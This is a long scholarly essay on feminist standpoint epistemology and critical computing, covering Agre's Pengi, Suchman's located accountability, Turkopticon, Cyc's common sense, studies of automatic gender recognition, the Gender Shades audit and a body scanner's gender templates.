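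Rolin's survey includes a good answer to this last point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A researcher who wants women to be free from sexual violence has no interest in pretending that they already are. Her values may lead her to look for a certain kind of evidence, but they can't guarantee that she will find it. This answer works only if she would accept contrary evidence. Rolin and Intemann agree that fit with the evidence is the most important test of a theory, so they are closer to Haack on this than the tone of the dispute suggests.

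Harding claims that research does better when it starts from marginalised lives. This is an empirical claim, and Cassandra Pinnick, an American philosopher, complained that Harding had offered no empirical evidence for it. She added that politics has a bad record in science, citing eugenics and the design of intelligence tests. Defenders have since pointed to particular cases, such as Wylie and Lynn Nelson's account of archaeologists whose attention to gender led them to study netting and basketry, which widened the evidence and reopened established hypotheses. Such cases show that the advantage sometimes exists, but sympathetic philosophers picked them, and they don't show how often the same starting point fails to help. Pinnick's objection therefore still applies to any general version of Harding's claim.

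In 1997, the political theorist Susan Hekman posed a dilemma for standpoint theorists. If there is one standpoint of women, it will misdescribe many women and probably reflect the lives of the white academics who wrote about it. If there are many standpoints, it is unclear where to stop dividing them, or why any one would be truer than the rest. Hartsock, Collins and Harding all replied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they moved away from claiming a general advantage in knowledge and towards claiming a practical one.

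Wylie replies by defending a limited version of the advantage. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), she writes that oppressed people "may know different things, or know some things better" because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. Researchers have to find out case by case which positions matter for which questions. Intemann combined this approach with the view that theories must be judged against evidence, and called the result feminist standpoint empiricism. Hekman's dilemma is a much weaker objection to this more modest claim. The drawback is that people can no longer use standpoint theory to decide in advance whom to believe.

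In her 2006 article *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology*, Rolin argues that the paradox depends on assuming that people must justify a neutral standard before they compare views. In her model, people are entitled to rely on a belief by default until someone gives them a reason to doubt it, at which point they must defend it or change it. The standards they use also come from a particular perspective and can be challenged in the same way. Engqvist objects that this makes justification depend on which challenges happen to come up, and not on the world. The objection is serious where power is unequal, because a junior employee, for example, may keep her doubts to herself.

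Engqvist prefers to separate two kinds of justification. In his example, a company asks its staff whether skin colour affects anyone's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white executive from a wealthy family, says no, because he knows his colleagues and trusts them to be fair. Henry, a cleaner of colour who went to a badly staffed school, says yes, because many people like him never get the education the job requires. Each man's answer fits his existing beliefs, but only Henry's reasons are of a kind that tends to lead to the truth. So all beliefs can depend on social position while some still have better grounds than others, which removes the contradiction. However, readers know that Henry has the better grounds because Engqvist tells them, whereas the company would have to find out whose grounds are better.

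### Deferring to whoever is in the room

Few philosophers defend automatic privilege, the claim that marginalised people know better simply because of their social position, but people sometimes act as though it were true. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a journalist, Helen, who gave up a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, and offered him her notes. Táíwò accepts the central ideas of standpoint theory but thinks the offer was a trap. He is Black, but he is also a professor who grew up with educational advantages and had never lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. He says that if he had grown up in one, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

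Táíwò argues that the people an injustice affects most are the least likely to reach a newsroom or a conference, and that those who do get there tend to differ from the rest of their group in relevant ways. People who defer to them can therefore wrongly feel that they are listening to the worst-off. He also writes that "oppression is not a prep school", because he doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything.

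He prefers the approach residents took in Flint, Michigan. A month after the city changed its water source in 2014, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency said the water was safe, and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. The residents had noticed the problem first, but they couldn't tell how much lead was in the water by looking at it. They handed out sample kits to neighbours and worked with scientists who had the laboratories to test the samples. Deferring to a Black official would not have helped, since the emergency manager who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the residents.

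### The two labels

It is hard to decide whether the message from the building firm is abusive, partly because the word "abusive" covers several questions. One is who sent the message to whom, and what had happened between them before. Another is how the recipient took it, and she is the best person to ask. A third is the moral question of whether anyone at work should have to put up with such remarks.

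A company that followed Haraway would keep both labels and record what each labeller could see and what experience they drew on, so that anyone could question the labels later. It wouldn't average them into "half abusive", which is neither labeller's view, or simply declare them equally valid. But it would still have to decide what the filter does with the message.

Hartsock and Collins would give the company reason to take the woman's label more seriously on whether such remarks work as put-downs, since women on building sites have had to learn which jokes come before worse treatment. But a standpoint is something a group works out together, so the company would also need to record what tradeswomen had concluded about remarks like this, and she might not agree with them. The company might also need better labels than "abusive" and "banter", since neither would let her say that a remark is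 mild once but wearing the fiftieth time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem before people had the concept of sexual harassment, when women who objected to what others called joking seemed humourless. Harding would want the record to cover the company itself, including who chose those two labels and what they assumed about building sites.

Longino would want the labellers to argue with each other, giving their reasons under a published definition of abuse. They would be able to get the definition changed, and they could disagree without risking their jobs. The company would record the decision, the reasons and any dissent. Her procedure suits this case best because it produces a decision that can be reopened. It works better when combined with Hartsock's advice about where to begin, since a team that has never heard from a tradeswoman may not think of the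 objection.

Suppose the woman chose "abusive" because she took the sender for a foreman and the recipient for a new apprentice. The chat log shows that the recipient runs the site and that the sender is her apprentice and younger brother. The recipient had just apologised for oversleeping and called herself a princess. Only someone who believed in automatic privilege would keep the woman's label. Hartsock and Collins describe an advantage in understanding how power works, which doesn't help anyone identify who sent a message. Longino requires the woman, as much as the man, to respond to criticism. In Rolin's terms, the log is a reason to doubt the label, so the woman has to defend it or change it.

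The man doesn't deserve much credit either, because he hadn't seen the log and was guessing from his experience of sites where he had felt at home. The company should change the label to "banter" and show labellers the surrounding conversation in future. The correction doesn't count against the woman's general belief that "princess" is usually a put-down when a foreman says it to an apprentice, because this wasn't such a case. But if the logs repeatedly showed that she had misread messages of this kind, the company would have reason to trust her less about them. Wylie would have to agree, since she treats advantage as something to find out case by case.

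## Critical computing as a way of designing

The company with the chat filter could correct its labels, publish its definitions and give tradeswomen a say in both without ever asking why it was building a filter. A company that builds a filter treats harassment as a property of messages, which software can detect one at a time. Tradeswomen might have replied that they could already tell which messages were abusive, and that they needed a way to report a foreman without losing shifts. Designers in critical computing question such assumptions. One of them might build the reporting tool and study who used it and who tried to stop it.

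Ethics checklists have similar aims. Many companies give their engineers one, with questions such as whether they tested the product on different groups of users. Checklists help busy people remember steps they might forget. Some also have a question about whether the team should build the product at all, but a team whose budget depends on finishing it is unlikely to decide against it.

Fairness engineers state mathematically what fair treatment would be and adjust a system until it complies. Mitra (2026), in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, quotes a standard from research on search engines called equity of attention, under which each item should get attention in proportion to its relevance:

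attention₁ / relevance₁ = attention₂ / relevance₂

Mitra worked for several years on rankings in which a job candidate whose profile scores 0.8 for relevance should get twice the attention of one who scores 0.4. He came to think that such rankings define a good system but not a good society. For example, an image search for "CEO" may return few women or people of colour. A fairness engineer would change the ranking, but Mitra suggests that the search company could instead use part of the page to teach how the work of women and people of colour came to be undervalued. This might irritate someone who only wanted a picture, but it shows how the two aims differ.

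Mitra also attaches a long list of commitments to critical work, including anti-capitalism and social constructionism, but critical computing doesn't require all of them. A designer can question the chat filter without opposing capitalism, and Haraway rejected the strong form of constructionism. A critical designer can also use fairness measures, which are often the quickest way to find out that something is wrong.

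Critical design is closer still to critical computing. The British designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby make objects to provoke debate. For a project in their book *Design Noir* (2001), they lent people furniture, including a table with compasses set into its top. The needles twitched when someone put a laptop on it. The table didn't protect anyone from electromagnetic fields, but was meant to make people wonder about them. Designers in critical computing more often want to make something that people can keep using. The boundary is loose, though. In *Shifting Borderland of Technoscience*, Lindtner, Cohn and colleagues count critical design among the methods that critical researchers in computing use.

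### Agre's critical technical practice

Philip Agre earned a doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) describes his attempt to reform AI from the inside. In the 1980s, most AI researchers explained action as planning. A program held a model of the world, worked out a series of steps to reach its goal, and then carried them out.

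Agre found this idea almost impossible to argue against, because researchers used the word "plan" in two ways. In their software, a plan was a data structure much like a small computer program, but when they talked about people, it was anything that gave behaviour an order. If Agre said that people don't get through the day by carrying out plans, his colleagues took him to be denying that behaviour had any order. If he wrote a program that worked differently, they could still describe it as planning.

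He had trouble finding a thesis topic because every idea he tried led back to a published solution. So he began to fill a notebook with detailed accounts of washing the dishes and taking out the rubbish. He made up names for what he noticed, such as "hassles" for small troubles that recur in a routine. One hassle was cutlery that kept sliding towards the waste disposal unit. Once he had the name, he noticed hassles in other activities, and writing each one out raised questions he hadn't been looking for. After a couple of years, his picture of daily life was very different from the one he had learned as a student. He also read philosophy and anthropology, with little success at first, because he tried to read every book as the specification for a machine.

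The essay is a memoir, not a set of instructions, but Phoebe Sengers and other design researchers later condensed Agre's approach into three steps. Designers identify the central metaphor of their field, notice what it marginalizes, and build something centred on what was marginalized. For Agre, the metaphor was solving a problem inside one's head, which marginalized routine activity in familiar surroundings.

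By 1997, Agre thought the method was less revolutionary than this summary suggests. He had once hoped to discard the foundations of AI and start again, but he came to think that nobody trained in a field can do that, because too many of its habits are unconscious and will reappear in whatever they build. He therefore put most emphasis on what happens when a system breaks down after it is built. Some breakdowns are trivial, but others are symptoms of a confusion that runs through the whole field, and a researcher who knows the field's history is more likely to tell them apart.

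### Pengi

Agre's best-known example is Pengi, a program written mostly by his fellow student David Chapman. It played a video game based on Pengo, in which a penguin moves around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. As Spector explains in *Situated Activity*, a bee that gets close enough kills the penguin. Both the penguin and the bees can kick a block to make it slide, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

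A conventional planning program would give every object a fixed name and record its position. It might store that block-213 is at position (427, 991) and that bee-23 is next to it. To decide whether to kick, it would look for a block and a bee that matched its rule. With 100 blocks and 5 bees, it would have 500 pairs to consider, and it would have to update its records whenever something moved.

Pengi represented things by their relation to the penguin, for example as "the bee on the other side of this block next to me". The same rule applied to whichever bee was there, so Pengi didn't need to detect when one bee replaced another. Researchers call this deictic representation, after the linguistic term for words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where.

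Spector gives two simple rules that such a program can use: when something is chasing you, run away, and if you run into a wall, kick through it. The penguin repeatedly flees and breaks through walls only because the rules, the maze and the bees keep recreating the same situations. The program contains no loop for this behavior, though someone watching might suppose that the penguin was following a plan that had one.

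Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered a critic, Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that a program which simply matched situations to actions would need to be impossibly large. Chapman wrote a smaller program with the same architecture as Pengi, called Blockhead, which copied a stack of lettered blocks. In his demonstration there were 45 blocks, which allowed 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements. Blockhead coped by keeping track of five places at a time, rather as a person might keep a finger on a line of text:

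1. It marked the block at the bottom of the stack it was copying.
2. It looked for another block with the same letter and marked that too.
3. It moved a third marker up to the top of whatever was piled on this second block.
4. It moved the pile to the table, one block at a time, until the second block was clear.
5. It put the clear block on the new stack, moved the first marker up by one block, and began again.

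The remaining two markers tracked the place on the table and the top of the new stack. Blockhead could clear away a pile without identifying the blocks in it, so most of the differences between the 10⁵⁶ arrangements didn't affect what it did. The program made its decisions with a circuit of only 152 logic gates.

The program Pengi behaved in an organised way without a plan or a full model of the world, both of which many researchers had assumed were necessary. But one program in one game couldn't show that people work like this, or that planning is useless. Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, accept that people often make and follow plans. Chapman also listed what he considered the best criticisms of the program: it could do only one thing, it didn't improve with practice, and it couldn't recognise some kinds of new situation.

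Agre's other criticism is more useful here. Pengi saw the game from above, as though from an infinite distance. It had no body and no real sense of being anywhere in particular, so any part of the screen might matter at any moment, and it had to track objects across the screen. Blockhead had a similar weakness. It was supposed to see the blocks through a camera image, but Chapman had saved time by letting its visual system read their positions directly from the simulation. In both cases, the researchers had removed the complete view of the world from the decision-making system but kept it in the visual system.

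Agre doesn't cite Haraway in the essay, but this is very close to her god trick. The resemblance is limited, because Haraway wanted knowledge to be located so that someone could answer for it. A penguin that represents "the bee chasing me" has a point of view, but nobody can ask it to justify that view. Anyone who wanted to know why the game looked as it did, or why a program should play it at all, had to ask Agre and Chapman.

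### Located accountability

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who spent twenty years in research at Xerox, asked this kind of question about designers. She was one of the critics whom Agre read while trying to work out what was wrong with AI. In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) takes up Haraway's statement that people should become answerable for what they learn how to see, and adds "for what we learn how to build". She argues that a technical system contains somebody's knowledge of how other people live or work. A database for lawyers, for instance, depends on somebody's idea of what legal work is, so it makes sense to ask whose idea it was and where they got it.

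Suchman describes two common ways in which designers avoid answering for their part in a system. In "design from nowhere", they define other people's problems and deliver solutions without saying where they or their users are situated. This suits a company that wants to sell the same product everywhere. In what she calls detached intimacy, designers are deeply involved with their colleagues and employer but have little contact with anyone who might seriously challenge their work, and they leave responsibility to the company. Her alternative is located accountability, in which designers work out their own place among the people who make and use a system and take responsibility for their part in it. She doesn't think they can control the rest. No single person was responsible for the outcome in a firm as large as hers, but she knew that people could easily use this as an excuse.

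Her main example is a project at a large law firm. The lawyers told her team about a group on a lower floor who coded documents for a database, work they described as mindless and obvious to automate or outsource. Downstairs, the researchers found temporary workers reading thousands of documents and making judgements about each one, under a supervisor who cared a great deal about accuracy. The supervisor thought her staff could take on some of the junior lawyers' work, and that the lawyers made poor use of the database because they didn't know what it could do. The researchers also watched the lawyers and found much of their work was routine too.

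Suchman's team decided to design for the coders and built a prototype that would automate the tedious parts of the job and leave the judgements to the staff. Then the firm's director of technology rang to ask about the project and mentioned that senior managers were thinking of closing the coding department and shipping the documents to the Philippines. The director asked the researchers not to tell the supervisor, who didn't know how far the plan had gone.

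They didn't tell her. They said they were preparing a report for management, checked with her that it described her work correctly, and then used it to argue that the firm would lose something of value if it automated or outsourced the coding. Suchman doesn't claim that this changed anyone's mind. The design work ended with the prototype. Meanwhile, the coders had found their own way to cut costs, by entering codes straight into the database instead of writing them on paper forms first. When the project ended, their jobs looked safe for the time being.

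The story is good evidence that designers who talk only to the people in charge can get a job badly wrong. It also exposes a gap in the principle, because a designer who has located herself knows whom she is accountable to but still has to decide whose claim comes first. The researchers were accountable both to the supervisor, whose work they were redesigning, and to the managers who had let them into the building, and for a while they couldn't be open with both. Suchman calls this a dilemma and says she only partly resolved it.

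Suchman also applies Haraway's objection to making one language the standard for every translation. Makers of office equipment had promised universal languages for exchanging documents between devices, but according to research she cites, they had produced something more like islands of customised equipment. She prefers to assume that old and new devices will keep working side by side, and suggests giving design awards to people who make them work well together.

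### From Aarhus to a design programme

Researchers with these interests have met in Aarhus, Denmark, every ten years since 1975. The early meetings had close links with Scandinavian projects in which computer scientists worked with trade unions. Sengers, Kirsten Boehner, Shay David and Joseph Kaye presented reflective design at the 2005 conference, titled *Critical Computing: Between Sense and Sensibility*.

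They argued that designers should examine the values they unknowingly build into their products, and that those products should help users do the same. Agre gave them the idea of looking for what a field leaves out. Most researchers who worked on emotion and computers treated a feeling as information that a machine could detect from someone's face or voice and pass on. This left out the interpretation that people do for each other all day. Affector, one of the group's projects, was a video link between the neighbouring offices of two friends. Software distorted the picture according to rules that the friends could change, and they decided for themselves how to interpret each other's mood from the distortions.

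Shaowen Bardzell gave the feminist side of the programme its best-known form in *Feminist HCI* (2010), where HCI stands for human-computer interaction. She proposed six qualities for designers to aim at:

- Pluralism means that designers don't impose a single point of view on everyone.
- Participation means that the people who will use a product help to shape it.
- Advocacy means that designers try to improve people's lives, while questioning their own right to decide what counts as an improvement.
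- Ecology means that designers consider everyone and everything their product affects, including people who never use it.
- Embodiment means that designers treat users as people with bodies, and with the desires and feelings that go with them.
- Self-disclosure means that users can see what a product assumes about them.

These qualities give a design team something to discuss, but they aren't pass-or-fail tests, and they can conflict. A team that sides with the tradeswomen about the word "princess" is practising advocacy, but the man from the building sites might reasonably say that it has been less careful about pluralism. Bardzell builds doubt into her account of advocacy, which suggests that she saw this difficulty, but designers still have to settle each case themselves.

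In the same year, Lilly Irani, Janet Vertesi, Paul Dourish, Kavita Philip and Rebecca Grinter proposed postcolonial computing. They argued that every design project, in California as much as in Bangalore, brings together people with different histories and unequal power. Companies that sold software abroad had often treated a country's culture as a fixed set of traits and adapted the product to fit them. A company that adapts its email assistant for Jakarta but not for London has made London the unmarked category. Design methods also assume a particular setting. A workshop in which junior staff criticise the boss's ideas only works where they can do so safely. Where they can't, a visiting designer may mistake their silence for agreement.

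### Turkopticon

Irani also helped to build the field's best-known working system, for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. On this website, employers called requesters post small tasks, such as labelling a photograph or transcribing a receipt, often for a few cents each. Requesters could reject work without giving a useful reason and keep it without paying. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which other requesters used to decide who could do their tasks. Workers could not rate requesters on the site. Amazon advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence", a metaphor that draws attention away from the people waiting to be paid.

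Irani and Six Silberman, then graduate students, began by posting a task that asked workers what a bill of rights for the site should contain. About half of the 67 people who replied complained that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly, and many wanted faster payment. Irani and Silberman then built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers score requesters on how well they communicated, how generously and how promptly they paid, and how fairly they judged work. The scores appeared beside the requester's name while a worker was choosing tasks on Amazon's pages. Because the software ran in the workers' browsers, Amazon didn't have to adopt it. The name is a joke about the panopticon, a prison design in which guards can watch inmates without being seen.

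Thousands of workers installed Turkopticon, and there is unusually good evidence that its scores were informative. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), the economists Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov had tasks done for requesters with good and bad reputations. Work for requesters with good reputations paid about 40 per cent more per hour, because the tasks went faster and less of the work was rejected. In another experiment, requesters with good reputations attracted workers more quickly. A worker who checked the scores could therefore expect to earn more. This doesn't show that Turkopticon raised pay across Mechanical Turk, since other workers may still have done the badly paid tasks.

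Irani and Silberman had doubts about their success. They had hoped the tool would draw attention to the problem and push Amazon to change its rules. In 2013 they reported that Amazon hadn't done so, and that they now had to maintain software that workers relied on. They also worried that by making the site more bearable, they were helping to keep it as it was.

In *Stories We Tell About Labor* (2016), Turkopticon's two designers were uneasy about their own reputation. Journalists and academics often described them as clever designers who had rescued helpless workers. But workers had written the reviews and helped to moderate them, and many had already been helping each other on web forums. Calling the work "design" brought prestige to the people who made the first version, but very little to those who answered the emails and kept out fake reviews. The paper applies located accountability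 to praise, where designers have less reason to practise it. Workers later took over running Turkopticon and turned it into a campaigning organisation.

### Where the field stands

CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction, has had a subcommittee for critical computing, sustainability and social justice since 2021. It is one of sixteen subcommittees reviewing papers for CHI 2026, whose organisers expected more than 4,000 submissions. The subcommittee asks for work in pursuit of "meaningful alternatives to the status quo". Its example papers include Bardzell's and a study of how Muslim women in the United States track their periods.

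A group of researchers is also setting up an annual Critical Computing Conference. They held planning sessions in Aarhus, Seattle and Manila in 2025. In *Critical Computing Online Gathering*, Rosner invited people to a fourth session, online on 24 June 2026, and asked for short, unfinished pieces that other participants could respond to. ACM SIGCHI, the main professional body in the field, welcomed the conference that May in its *Announcements* (2026) as an addition to those it sponsors, though it had not yet confirmed the sponsorship.

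Lindtner and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that companies now hold much of the data and money needed for research on large systems, so critics of those systems have to work with or within those companies. Employees of Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Sony are indeed among the people who handle papers for the CHI subcommittee. Agre would probably have approved of this arrangement, though with some nervousness. He wanted critics to stay involved in engineering, and he found it hardest to remain constructive with researchers whose basic ideas he thought were badly wrong. A subcommittee makes criticism easier to publish, but critics can also use it to avoid those researchers more easily.

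### The complaint that critique builds nothing

Agre's colleagues told him that if his ideas were so good, he should use them to write a program that solved problems better than anyone else's. Many engineers still feel this way about critical work. Critical work can produce usable systems, such as Turkopticon, which thousands of people used to choose their work. But the engineers have a point that it often doesn't. Suchman's project stopped at a prototype, Affector was for two people, and much of the work in the field ends with a paper.

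Agre replied that a field needs room for criticism that doesn't come with a new system, or many useful criticisms will go unpublished. AI researchers, he added, made claims about human thought but answered questions about those claims by saying that their programs worked. He also argued that a critic who has to prove the point in a program must use the field's existing methods, which may bring back the assumptions in dispute, as they did in Pengi. These are good reasons not to demand a better system from every critic. But a critic could also use them to defend a bad criticism indefinitely, by always blaming the field's language for the lack of results.

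Adoption is a poor measure in any case. Mitra finds little evidence that the big search companies have applied fairness research to questions of social justice, although that research consists largely of usable methods. Researchers, critical or not, seldom decide what a company sells. An idea may also spread for reasons its authors dislike. Agre thought the Pengi paper was popular partly because the American military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots.

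It is better to ask critics to predict what will go wrong, as Agre himself recommended. When a design seems to rest on a mistake about people, he wrote, a critic should first work out what trouble the mistake ought to cause in practice, and then look for it. If abuse isn't a property of single messages, the chat filter should flag friends who tease each other and miss a foreman who bullies an apprentice without ever writing a rude word. The company can check for both errors. If it finds them, a longer list of rude words won't help much, and it has a reason to reconsider the reporting tool. If it doesn't find them, Agre's advice is to ask why people have overlooked them. This is worth asking because the labels or the tests may have hidden the errors. But he doesn't mention that the errors may not exist and the critic may have been wrong about the filter.

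## Norms written into categories and knowledge bases

Before a company can count its chat filter's errors, someone has to decide that every message is either "abusive" or "banter". A critic who thinks these are the wrong categories can't use the error rate as evidence, because the company calculates it using those categories. Norms entered computer systems this way long before language models began learning them from text. People decided what exists, how to classify it, and what counts as common knowledge, then entered those decisions by hand.

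### Whose common sense

An expert system combines a store of facts about one subject, such as tax law, with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Such programs could perform well on their subject but make absurd mistakes just outside it. *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity* (Adam and Furnival, 1995) mentions medical programs that asked male patients whether they were pregnant.

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply the common sense that these programs lacked. His engineers wrote down, one statement at a time, what they thought everyone knew. One statement is that if you are in Manchester, your left foot is in Manchester too. Another is that a driver in late twentieth-century America who is less than five miles an hour over the limit probably won't get a speeding ticket. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha thought this knowledge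 belonged to everyone, whether "a professor, a waitress, a six-year-old child, or even a lawyer".

In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam asked whose common sense Cyc contained, and found much of her answer in how its engineers handled disagreement. Keyes and Creel (2022) explain in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* that the engineers attached a "belief" tag to minority opinions. Everything without the tag counted as knowledge and belonged to what the engineers called TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe. The statement about speeding had no tag, but Adam objected that a driver's race, sex, age and car all affect the chance of a ticket, and that the builders were mostly white, middle-class, professional men.

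Her objection doesn't make the statement false. Suppose one group of drivers gets a ticket 1% of the time and another group 4% of the time. A ticket is unlikely for both, but the second group's risk is four times as high, and nobody reading the entry would think to ask about the difference.

The builders acknowledged in the name that this was their own view of the world, which many companies don't do, and by Haraway's standard this located it. But Keyes and Creel point out that someone who disagreed with Cyc had few ways to challenge it. The engineers could store several competing models side by side, and they did so for rival theories in economics. They reserved this treatment for theories "judged to be of similar intellectual status" and gave other dissent the tag. This is the best evidence in Adam's case, because the builders had a way to record honest disagreement and chose whose views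 deserved it.

Adam and Furnival also worried that Cyc might come to contain entries about how women or ethnic minorities ought to behave. They give no example, so this was a warning about what the design allowed. It is easier for a critic to find and delete such an entry in a hand-written store of facts than to remove a similar norm from a model that has learned from text.

Trans men can be pregnant, but Adam and Furnival called the question about pregnancy "ridiculous" when the patient is a man. If a hospital built this assumption into its software, nobody would ask a trans man whether he was pregnant before an X-ray. Adam and Furnival criticized other people's common sense but relied on their own here, which is roughly what one would expect from their argument.

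Adam's other example was Soar, a program that the American AI researcher Allen Newell developed as a general model of problem-solving. It searches through the possible states of a problem for one that matches its goal. Newell and Herbert Simon had based their account of problem-solving on experiments with young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who worked alone on rather artificial tasks. The students couldn't ask anyone for help, and Adam noted that Soar's method had no place for help either. Her point was that nobody had checked whether women or older people solve such puzzles differently, though she didn't show that they do.

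### What the builders didn't count as knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among people who built expert systems. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reported that they thought of their work as building programs and left out much of what filled their days, such as meetings and dealing with colleagues.

The builders were just as selective when they studied the experts whose knowledge they wanted to capture. For example, a hypothetical nurse may know which patients falsely say they have taken their tablets. If the interviewer asks only for rules that connect symptoms with drugs, this knowledge never comes up, and the program will treat every patient as truthful. Builders said their systems would "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning they failed abruptly on cases beyond what they contained. They regarded this as a technical problem,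 but Forsythe argued that their unspoken assumptions about knowledge were part of the cause.

The lawyers in Suchman's study called other people's document coding mindless. Snobbery can't be the whole explanation, because the builders Forsythe studied overlooked the same sort of activity in their own jobs.

Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts more of the blame on the programming. Anyone who represents knowledge formally has to decide in advance what kinds of things exist, and the available methods were restrictive. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better methods would have helped if the builders already knew what was missing and couldn't express it, but not if Forsythe was right that they didn't know what to add.

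### Two labels for gender

Engineers still make such decisions in systems that learn from examples, because somebody chooses the labels. Automatic gender recognition is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph or video. For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences in pattern recognition and found 58 papers from 1995 to 2017 that developed this software or used it to test a more general method.

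Keyes checked each paper for three assumptions about gender. Gender had exactly two values in 55 papers (94.8 per cent), was something a person couldn't change in 42 (72.4 per cent), and depended on visible anatomy in 35 (60.3 per cent). The last two figures are lower mostly because many papers never discussed those questions. One team, puzzled by a picture labelled "female", wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig".

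Keyes also examined 12 papers in human-computer interaction that used such software, mostly to study social media. None mentioned trans people or the limits of the two labels. One team compared the software's output with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. Among 2,433 users whose profiles contained words such as "wife" or "mother", the software classified 82 per cent as female. It therefore did rather badly even with people whose descriptions of themselves fitted its two labels.

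Keyes was the only reader and had to judge what papers implied, so someone else might classify a few of them differently, but only a very different reading would substantially change the count of 55 out of 58. Keyes discloses being trans and warns readers not to take the paper as "the trans view".

A later review suggests that researchers had changed little by 2020. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, read 50 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found seven that considered trans or non-binary people. These seven almost always used the term "gender transformation", which the reviewers had not seen elsewhere in English discussions of trans people, and some reduced transition to little more than hormone treatment. The two reviews can't establish a trend, because the later one stopped searching at 50 papers and covers a period that overlaps with Keyes's.

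### What an average conceals

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial products that used the same two labels. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the upper three points "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were as follows:

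| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

The overall error is the average of the four groups' errors, weighted by their size. For Microsoft, in percentage points:

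(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) ≈ 6.3

The product was 93.7 per cent accurate overall, but darker-skinned women account for about 70 per cent of its errors (4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points), though they appear in about a fifth of the photographs. A customer who read only the overall figure would not have known this.

To check whether poor photographs from some parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were consistent and sharp. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The researchers couldn't establish the cause because the companies hadn't described their training data, but they found that 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people in two public collections of faces had lighter skin. They also suggested that the training data might have contained too few of the face shapes, or ways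 of looking feminine, common among the women the software misclassified.

Auditing Microsoft's system by sex alone would have shown an error rate of 10.7 per cent for women, and auditing it by skin alone would have shown 12.9 per cent for darker-skinned people, both well below the 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women. Costanza-Chock, in *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, connects this with the court cases behind Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality. Black women who sued General Motors lost because the company had hired white women and because the court saw too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. In another case, a court doubted that a Black woman could represent women as a group. The courts treated sex and race as separate categories, with white women as the default in the category of sex.

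The figures in the table are out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 per cent of these women, respectively. This is good evidence that publicity made a difference, since the companies that improved were the ones the first audit had named. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender from faces.

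Reducing errors doesn't necessarily benefit the people concerned. Keyes and Creel write that technology companies have used worries about bias to justify collecting a wider range of faces, which makes their surveillance more complete.

### The airport scanner

In June 2017 Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary, transgender professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went through security at the Detroit airport. The body scanner worked roughly like this:

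1. An officer looked at the traveller and pressed a button for "male" or "female".
2. The machine measured the outline of the traveller's body through the clothes, and software compared it with a statistical template for the sex the officer had chosen.
3. If part of the outline differed too much from the template, the screen showed a yellow block there on a diagram of a body.
4. An officer then searched the traveller by hand. Men were supposed to search men, and women to search women.

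The software flagged Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer pressed "female" and the chest if the officer pressed "male", so either button led to a search. The search raised the question of gender again, because a male or female officer had to do it and "neither", though an honest answer, was not an acceptable one. On this occasion a male officer said he would do it, but a female officer stopped him, asked Costanza-Chock's preference and did the search herself while other travellers watched.

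This is one person's account, and Costanza-Chock inferred the templates from what the screen displayed. The account doesn't show how often the scanner flagged other people without good reason. But the design and one person whose body fits neither template are enough to support the argument.

Better guesses about gender wouldn't have helped, since both buttons set off the alarm. A more precise scan might have made things worse by detecting more reliably that the body differed from the template. The manufacturer could have widened the "female" template to include more bodies, but the software might then have missed more objects that women were hiding.

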